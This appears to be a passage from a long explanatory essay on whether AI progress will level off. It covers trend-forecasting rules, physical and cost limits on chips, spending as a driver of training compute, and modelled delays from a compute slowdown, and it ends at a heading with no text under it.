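Official forecasters have made the opposite mistake to naive extrapolation. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander describes a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares solar power installations with successive WEO forecasts (almost certainly the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook). Year after year, the forecasters expected annual installations to level out or fall, but in Alexander's account, installations kept growing at the same rate.

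If annual solar installations are forecast to stay constant, total capacity still grows, but the forecast puts the inflection point at the present, as many early logistic fits do. If installations instead grow by 30% a year, the forecast for annual installations is too low by a factor of 3.7 after five years.

Alexander found the same pattern in United Nations projections of falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed a levelling-off that didn't happen. His worst example is an S-curve fitted to AI progress. But he chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often forecasters predict a ceiling too early.

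Experts can also be too optimistic about a technology. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. For solar panels, their method gave a central forecast of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013, but also a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Simply extending a trend line, or bending it, does not show how likely such an outcome is.

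Airspeed records show how badly an exponential forecast can fail. The record rose from 755 km/h in 1939 to 3,331 km/h in 1965, doubling about every 12 years, but the record for jet aircraft has stood at about 3,530 km/h since 1976. If the doubling had continued, the record would have passed 100,000 km/h by 2026, more than twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

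When nobody understands the causes of a trend well enough to calculate its limit, Alexander recommends defaulting to Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He applies the rule to AI progress, dates the current era from 2019, and gets a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

To derive this number, suppose we come across a trend at a random moment in its life and have no other idea of how long such trends last. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. A trend that is a years old will last at least s more years if that share is no more than a/(a + s), so

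probability of at least s more years = a/(a + s)

Under this formula, a seven-year-old trend has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years. The remaining 2/9 is Alexander's 22%. The formula describes a Pareto distribution, in which a few trends last far longer than most.

Setting the probability to one half gives s = a, so the median remaining life of a trend equals its current age. The average remaining life is infinite because a few trends last very long. Alexander states the rule using both the average and the median, but only the median version gives 22%. A Pareto distribution with an average remaining life of seven years would give 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

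The start date matters even more. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start for AI, and also describes the rule as counting from the last time the trend changed. If AI progress last changed pace in 2024, the trend is only two years old. Someone who sees AI as a continuation of Moore's law could count from 1965. The table shows the chance that the trend ends within two years of 2026 under each assumption. Its last column assumes a constant yearly risk of ending, with a median remaining life equal to the trend's age.

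| Start of the trend | Pareto, median remaining life equals age | Pareto, average remaining life equals age | Constant yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 2019 | 22% | 40% | 18% |
| 2017 | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| 1965 | 3% | 6% | 2% |

With a range from 2% to 75%, the rule does little to resolve a disagreement about AI. People who disagree about whether AI belongs to a long trend or a new one will put in different dates and get results that match the views they started with.

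The assumption that we ask at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has become impressive or seems to be faltering. Even at random moments, the rule is right only in a limited sense. For any trend that eventually ends, its median forecast is too short throughout the first half of the trend's life and too long throughout the second. In 2004, when clock speeds had just stalled after rising for 33 years, the rule would have predicted another 33 years of growth and given only a 6% chance that growth would end within two.

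The rule also covers any change in a trend's shape, including an acceleration. In 1939, when the cost of computing had been flat for almost 90 years, the rule would have given about a 5% chance of a change within five years. Costs began to fall quickly around 1944. Alexander's 22% therefore includes the possibility that AI progress speeds up, so the chance that it levels off within two years would be lower.

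## What limits could flatten the progress of chips?

Engineers can use physics to estimate how little energy a computation could use and how small a transistor could become. These estimates are useful because the age of a trend and a curve fitted to its early years reveal little about its ceiling. By the best estimate, the energy efficiency of chips could still improve more than a hundredfold, though rising costs could slow progress long before then.

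### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information always releases heat. A bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it forces both into one. The chip's surroundings have to absorb the lost disorder as heat, and the minimum amount is

E = k·T·ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

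Real chips use far more. The next table compares this minimum with typical energy costs collected by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the standard type of chip.)

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
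| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Fetching a bit from external memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Part of this gap is unavoidable. A transistor that stored a bit with barely more than the minimum energy would flip at random from heat, so a reliable one needs 10 to 100 times as much. Each operation also switches many transistors and charges the wires between them. Ho and colleagues therefore model the cost as

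energy per operation = Q·N + C·ℓ·N·V²

Here N is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the energy per switch, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, ℓ is the length of wire per transistor, and V is the supply voltage.

Ho and colleagues estimated how far engineers could lower each quantity. A bare circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at any time, so N is at least 30. Control circuits could raise it to 3,000. Supply voltage could fall from 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. In theory, transistors still work at 0.036 volts, but a transistor that is on would carry only four times as much current as one that is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the lower voltage saved. Ho and colleagues' best case assumes that the capacitance of a metre of wire could fall tenfold, which is optimistic because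 it has hardly changed since 2007.

Ho and colleagues drew random values from all these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with Nvidia's H100 chip, they converted it to 16-bit operations by dividing by 16, because a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. The result is about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the headroom could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

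The estimate excludes optical and analogue chips. It also excludes reversible computing, which would recover most of the energy instead of releasing it as heat. Any of these could start a new S-curve with a higher ceiling, but Ho and colleagues consider reversible designs very hard to build with current chip technology.

Newer chips have used up little of the headroom. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 1,100 watts. Speed usually halves when the number of bits doubles, which implies about 2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, 45% more than the H100. That would leave about 143-fold headroom.

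With 4-bit numbers, however, the B300 performs 14,000 trillion operations per second, and the headroom is 370-fold. The two results differ because Ho and colleagues assume that halving the number of bits cuts the energy to a quarter, while actual chips have gained less. They aimed only to estimate the ceiling to within a factor of ten, and the discrepancy is well within that.

### How small can a transistor become?

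Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), bases its forecast on size instead of energy. The research organisation's paper finds that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all the growth in speed among 1,948 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. It extends both trends subject to two limits: transistors stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, close to the size of a single atom, and each core needs a minimum number of transistors.

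In the resulting curve, growth is exponential until transistors stop shrinking, at a median date of 2030. It then slows while designers fit in more cores, and stops at a median date of 2033. Most of the simulated curves flatten between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. No one can predict the ceiling from the earlier part of such a curve, so the forecast depends entirely on the assumed limits.

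Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left out tensor cores, the circuits that AI chips use to multiply matrices. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card reached the bottom of their predicted range in 2025, with about 105 trillion operations per second outside its tensor cores. That was only 27% more than the RTX 4090 of 2022, so growth by this measure may already be slowing. With tensor cores, the B300 performs about 1,100 trillion operations per second in a shortened 32-bit format, already above the top of the range. The forecast may prove right about the circuits it covers, but it predicted the computing power available for AI poorly.

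The forecast's measure of transistor size also no longer matches the transistors' physical dimensions. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the manufacturing process's name, such as "3 nm", because it used to closely follow a transistor's smallest dimension. But the gates of neighbouring transistors in a 3 nm process are about 48 nanometres apart. IBM has announced a process it calls 0.7 nm (More Than Moore, *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*). That figure is at the forecast's limit, but the transistors are still far larger than an atom.

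In 2022 the IRDS, a roadmap the chip industry uses for planning, forecast that shrinking would end around 2028, and that date still looks reasonable. According to Tom's Hardware, the 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the large chip makers, has the spacing between gates shrinking until 2030 and then staying the same. Imec's roadmap still continues to a "0.3 nm" process in 2038, because imec expects manufacturers to start stacking transistors. Wccftech reports that imec expects no process below 1 nm before 2034.

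Estimates of how much further density could rise vary widely. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, a 2021 essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, disputes the view that density gains will soon end. Epoch AI summarises the essay's estimate as a further 20- to 100-fold gain, depending on whether stacking works. If density doubles every three years, roughly its pace since 2008, that gain would take 13 to 20 years.

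### When progress costs too much

The energy ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues calculate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years of operation. Even if the chip were free, computing would become only 11 times cheaper. If energy efficiency also rose 207-fold, computing would become about 2,200 times cheaper at the same electricity price. Epoch AI cites a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who expected prices to level off only after a millionfold fall. A fall that large would require much cheaper electricity, fewer bits per number or a different kind of hardware.

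Progress also depends on a growing research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much to that growth. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline in research productivity in the semiconductor industry as 6.8% a year, which means the number of researchers has to double about every ten years to keep growth constant.

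This finding is compatible with both models. Growth stays exponential as long as the research effort rises fast enough. If the effort stops rising, the outcome depends on why productivity falls. If each doubling of density makes the next one harder by a fixed proportion, a constant number of researchers can keep raising density without limit, but ever more slowly. If productivity instead falls by 6.8% every year regardless of what engineers achieve, for example because the field is ageing, density levels off along a Gompertz curve.

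| Research effort | Why productivity falls | Gain in 20 years | Gain in 40 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every ten years | either reason | 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold | none |
| Constant | each doubling is harder | 80-fold | 810-fold | none |
| Constant | time passes | 44-fold | 117-fold | 160-fold |

The historical record can't separate the two explanations, because density doubled so regularly that time and progress advanced together.

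*Must-Read*, a comment published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, objects to the premise that constant effort should produce exponential growth. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added 32 million times as many transistors per unit of area as the first, with about 25 times as many researchers. By this standard, each researcher had become over a million times as productive. This is a fair criticism of the word "harder", but a forecaster who extrapolates an exponential still has to explain who will pay for the extra researchers.

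Factory costs raise the same problem. They double about every four years, as Denning and Lewis pointed out. If these costs dominate and each new factory processes as much silicon as the last, the cost per transistor halves every four years when density doubles every two. If density doubles only every three years, the cost takes 12 years to halve, and if it doubles every four years, the cost stops falling. A moderate slowdown in density growth can therefore stop the cost per transistor from falling long before transistors reach a physical limit.

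Some analysts think the industry is close to that point. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, January 2026) said that improvements in density, power use and chip cost had "slowed to a crawl" despite massive research, even as demand for chips boomed.

### Gains that engineers can make only once

AI chips have kept improving quickly partly because designers found gains other than smaller transistors. Many of these gains can't be repeated. The clearest case is precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now sometimes 4, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed. Only two halvings remain after 4 bits, and a 1-bit number can take only two values. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says there is "little or no room to shrink further".

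Most of the efficiency gain from the H100 to the B300 came from lower precision. With each chip at its lowest precision, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 for the B300, operations per joule rose about 4.5-fold in three years, or 65% a year. The switch from 8 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of 3.1, and all other improvements together account for a factor of 1.45, or 13% a year. This comparison covers only two chips, and Nvidia designed the B300 to be especially fast at 4 bits. But if efficiency at fixed precision continues to rise that slowly, growth in operations per joule will drop sharply once chips stop moving to lower precision.

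Gains from specialisation are also limited. A processor spends much of its energy and area on fetching and directing instructions. A tensor core spreads this overhead over many operations. The first version, in 2017, did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that tensor cores and the move to 16-bit arithmetic together raised performance about tenfold. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 still has roughly ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need, so designers can perhaps make one more gain of that size.

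A single jump can greatly raise a fitted growth rate. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the 16-bit performance of each year's best Nvidia data-centre GPU grew by 69% a year between 2007 and 2025. If underlying growth were 39% a year, a tenfold jump halfway through an 18-year series of evenly spaced data would raise the fitted rate to 69%.

Designers have also made room for AI circuits by neglecting other uses. Since 2022, Nvidia's best chips have become slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations. In 2025, AMD's top GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at such arithmetic.

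Packaging and stacking are easier to repeat, but they don't solve the cost problem. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, join two pieces of silicon because current manufacturing equipment can hardly make a single piece any larger. Four pieces would double performance again but need about twice as much silicon and power. Stacking transistors fits more of them into the same area and can shorten the wires between them. But each doubling needs twice as many layers, and the heat escaping through each square millimetre doubles unless the energy per operation falls.

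### How fast are AI chips improving now?

By the latest measurements, AI chips are still getting cheaper and more efficient at rates comparable to those of earlier decades. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Between early 2023 and late 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in late 2026, still gives this figure.

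| Measure | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 16-bit performance per dollar, Nvidia data-centre GPUs (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 16-bit performance per watt, best Nvidia GPU of each year (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Performance per watt, leading AI chips (Epoch AI) | up to 2024 | 40% | 2.1 years |
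| Performance per watt, A100 to B200 (Epoch AI) | 2020–2024 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| 16-bit performance per watt, H100 to B300 | 2022–2025 | 13% | 5.6 years |

Performance per dollar has grown unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, which a forecaster could have mistaken for a plateau. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

Epoch AI tries to exclude the effect of lower precision by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits. If halving the bits exactly doubles a chip's speed, its score doesn't change. But the B300 is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its 4-bit score is 56% higher. Epoch AI's figures imply that it rates this type of chip at its 4-bit speed. Using the 8-bit score instead would lower average performance per dollar at the end of 2025 by almost a fifth.

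Prices also include profit margins. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers more than three times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners' price, while other companies pay a price that includes Nvidia's margin. If competition reduced that margin, computing would become cheaper, but this would again be a one-time gain.

The efficiency estimates are less consistent. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of about two years. A later Epoch AI overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only 29% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance per watt of complete AI supercomputers grew 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

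Peak speed may not be the right measure either. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, grew by only 23% a year across all Nvidia data-centre GPUs, so some programs can't use the extra arithmetic. But the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a late-2026 entry in *AI chips*, Epoch AI's list of its research. Better memory and faster links between chips can therefore make useful output grow faster than the number of operations.

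Chips would use up the remaining 143-fold headroom at 16 bits around 2040 if efficiency grows 40% a year, or about 2065 if it grows 13% a year. Efficiency has reached only 0.7% of the energy limit, so if it follows a logistic curve, it should still be growing at more than 99% of its starting rate. Even if the limit is five times lower, growth should have slowed by less than 4%. A marked slowdown in the next few years would therefore more likely come from rising costs or the end of one-off gains than from a logistic approach to the energy limit.

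## How much of the growth in AI computing power rests on spending?

The computing power used to train AI systems has grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6). The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of only 1.49 a year since 2023. The remaining factor of about 3.4 a year (5/1.49) must come from larger budgets and longer training runs.

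### Splitting a fivefold year

Growth factors multiply, so comparing their shares requires logarithms. Since ln 1.49/ln 5 ≈ 0.25, cheaper computation explains about a quarter of the growth, and money and time explain the rest. Epoch AI separately estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, close to the 5/1.49 ≈ 3.4-fold left for money and time. This cost reflects the length of a run, because a longer run uses the same chips for more time.

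The growth can also be split into faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. In data that mostly start in 2018, Epoch AI found that the speed of each chip rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these account for 27%, 41% and 33% of the growth. Some of the increase in chip speed came from spending more on each chip, not from better price-performance. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as its P100 of 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation.

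Training runs can't keep getting longer at this pace. Suppose a developer wants to finish on a certain date and can't change the chips or the algorithms after starting. Starting D years before that date gives D years of computing, but with technology that is D years old at the end. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the useful result is proportional to

D·e^(−gD)

which is largest at D = 1/g. With chips improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, g is ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is also the central estimate of Epoch AI, which finds that the length of runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027. The 90% confidence interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

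The next table shows how fast training compute would grow if its sources of growth ended one after another. The 70% in the third row is roughly how fast the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending.

| Scenario | Growth a year | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything continues as since 2020 | 5x | 5 months | 4.3 years |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6x | 6.5 months | 5.4 years |
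| Spending on chips also slows to 70% a year | 2.5x | 9 months | 7.4 years |
| Only price-performance still improves | 1.49x | 1.7 years | 17 years |

Every row shows exponential growth, so computing power would not hit a ceiling even if spending stopped growing. On a logarithmic chart, though, a slowdown from the first row's rate to the last row's would look a lot like the top of an S-curve.

### The record up to 2026

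Training compute has grown unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending. Growth seems to have slowed once training runs passed about 10²² operations. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that this was because developers then needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Its trend excludes two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them would make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

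The next irregularity was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably the first GPT system trained with less compute than its predecessor. Developers first pre-train a language model on a huge amount of text, then post-train it to improve its behaviour and performance on particular tasks. Pre-training usually took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. In 2024, new methods for training AI systems to reason made post-training much more productive. As an illustration, Epoch AI suggests that spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match the results of spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the older methods.

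Like GPT-5, most of the best systems in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied that compute by 56 over the same period. The fivefold trend therefore describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the most capable systems.

By the same analysis, OpenAI's computing budget for research and development still grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that most of the company's 2024 computing power went to experiments. The cost of the final training run is therefore a poor measure of what a new system costs to develop.

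Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its trend, because the savings from post-training can't last. One estimate is that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and further increases would then raise total training compute almost in proportion.

It is hard to check whether this has happened because the developers of closed AI systems rarely publish their training compute, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on such systems after early 2025. The largest training run it has identified is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Extrapolating the fivefold trend gives about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest run by November 2026.

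### Data centres and capital spending

Data centres are easier to track because they appear in satellite images and permit applications. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz and colleagues, found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold each year, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold and their power needs doubled. In March 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus, which had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. If the trends continue, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues thought that companies could probably get the chips and the money, but that a shortage of power might force them to spread training over several sites.

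Construction has since sped up, at least for the largest sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2, the largest in November 2026, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that pace, the largest site would reach about six million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by then, so the trend will slow unless someone else builds a larger site first.

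| Measure | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5x | 5 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3x | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputer, up to 2025 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3x | 10 months |
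| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7x | 16 months |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49x | 1.7 years |

The last two rows together explain the growth in chip sales. If spending rises 1.7-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power, sales of computing power should grow 2.5-fold a year, which matches the observed rate. The match is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for buildings and for machines unrelated to AI. Still, it suggests that spending accounts for a little over half of the growth in the world's new AI computing power. For the largest training runs, spending and longer runs together account for three-quarters of the growth.

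Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts capital spending by the large cloud companies at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 11% from the previous quarter. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the total for the year was expected to be nearly $700 billion. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that all AI capital spending will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy.

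Companies also have to turn money into electricity and chips. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, nine gigawatts would cost about $340 billion. The fast memory that AI chips need rose from 52% of their component costs in early 2024 to 63% in 2026. If memory prices rose by half, component costs would rise by almost a third.

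Shortages can also raise spending without adding any computing power. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, which You thinks was probably due to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Spending figures alone therefore overstate how much computing power those companies gained.

### When does the growth in spending have to slow?

AI developers have raised their spending faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

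You estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. The world total may grow more slowly, since chip sales now grow only 2.5-fold a year. In that case, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world by mid-2029, so their growth would have to slow before then.

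After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did. Chips become 1.49 times as cost-effective each year, so spending would have to grow by a factor of 4/1.49 ≈ 2.7 annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capital spending would have to reach about $19 trillion in 2030, or more than 15% of today's world economy. In You's view, this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. He doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because the stock of chips can keep growing for years on a flat budget.

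Delays could slow growth before the money runs out. A developer can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one or two years to build and a new chip factory four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time. Investors who want to see returns before they commit more money must then wait longer too. Extrapolating from OpenAI's growth, the article projects a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with the delays included.

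That five-year difference is uncertain. Adding one year per tenfold increase to the original schedule would move the date only to about 2032, so the result depends on how the delays build up. The article also gives the added wait as a year in one place and eight months in another. There was also no slowdown in the first year after the forecast, which assumed that OpenAI's computing budget would grow 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The longest delays, for chip factories, may still be to come.

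Borrowing has so far been easier than many expected. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. He concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing power. But suppliers that profit from the deal guaranteed much of this debt. Broadcom backed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion that paid for chips. Lenders without that guarantee, who are also repaid later, charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt. As of June, the five largest cloud companies' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would depend on lenders to fund further increases.

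Training data could also run short. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the data available by 2030 would be enough for a training run of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations. If training runs grew fivefold a year from the size of Grok 4's, they would pass the lower figure in mid-2028 and the upper one in mid-2033.

Forecasts of when scaling will slow range over several years, partly because forecasters mean different things by it. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the trends in training appear set to continue through 2030. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", both in the amount of compute and in the gains from scaling. He thinks developers can still increase reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, about tenfold before it needs as much compute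 as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

### What more compute buys

Slower growth in compute matters because AI systems improve by roughly equal steps for equal *multiples* of compute. This regularity is called a scaling law, and its usual form is

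error = constant × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and α is a small number. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. That makes α about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%. A millionfold increase takes 8.6 years at fivefold growth, but 35 years if only price-performance improves. Ord calls this "a pretty bad scaling relationship". The error in the formula is not the same thing as usefulness, however, and a small reduction in it may be worth a lot.

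Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Researchers measure the combined effect as *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Estimates of how fast this efficiency grows differ widely. Epoch AI uses threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold a year from the growth of time horizons, with a 95% confidence interval of about twofold to 37-fold.

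Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading AI systems. Taking out the 1.49-fold gain in chips leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year, which could reflect lower profit margins as well as better algorithms.

Growth in spending matters much less if algorithms keep improving at their current pace. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that, even with flat investment, threefold better algorithms and 1.4-fold better hardware each year would raise effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. With Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, that would take 1.1 to 2.2 years. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and the compute for experiments has been growing too. A flat budget could therefore slow both sources of progress.

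### How much a slowdown would delay AI systems

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of this effect. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, A·C, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β)·E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If experiments and training keep the same shares of total compute, then

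growth rate of time horizon = γ·(1 + λ/β)·growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so doubling the time horizon without changing the algorithms takes about 4.6 times as much compute. They quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, the time horizon grows almost 90% as fast as compute. In OpenAI's record for 2018–2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate.

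According to the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This result assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%. A stronger objection is that γ may not stay constant. They tested this on two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. A constant γ fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the gains levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

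The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown delays a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% reliability by seven years. It delays a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by only two years, because more of the growth towards that horizon happens before the slowdown. If γ falls as the data from the two families weakly suggest, the two-year delay also becomes seven years.

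The dates that Whitfill and colleagues project are less reliable than the mechanism they describe. Their model starts with time horizons doubling every seven months, but METR's newer data imply a doubling time closer to four months. On the faster trend, AI systems would reach more milestones before 2028, and a slowdown after that would cause shorter delays. The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems improve their own algorithms fast enough to make up for a lack of compute. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself.

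By a rough estimate from the same model, if spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, by 49% a year. If time horizons kept growing at the same rate as compute, they would double about every 21 months instead of every seven.

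## How far does the way AI capability is measured decide the shape of its curve?

Whitfill and colleagues measure AI progress by the time horizon, which can in principle keep doubling. On a test scored from 0 to 100%, the same progress has to level off as scores approach 100%. Part of the dispute about AI progress is therefore about the choice of measure, since the same AI systems can produce an exponential curve on one measure and an S-curve on another.

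### Why test scores flatten

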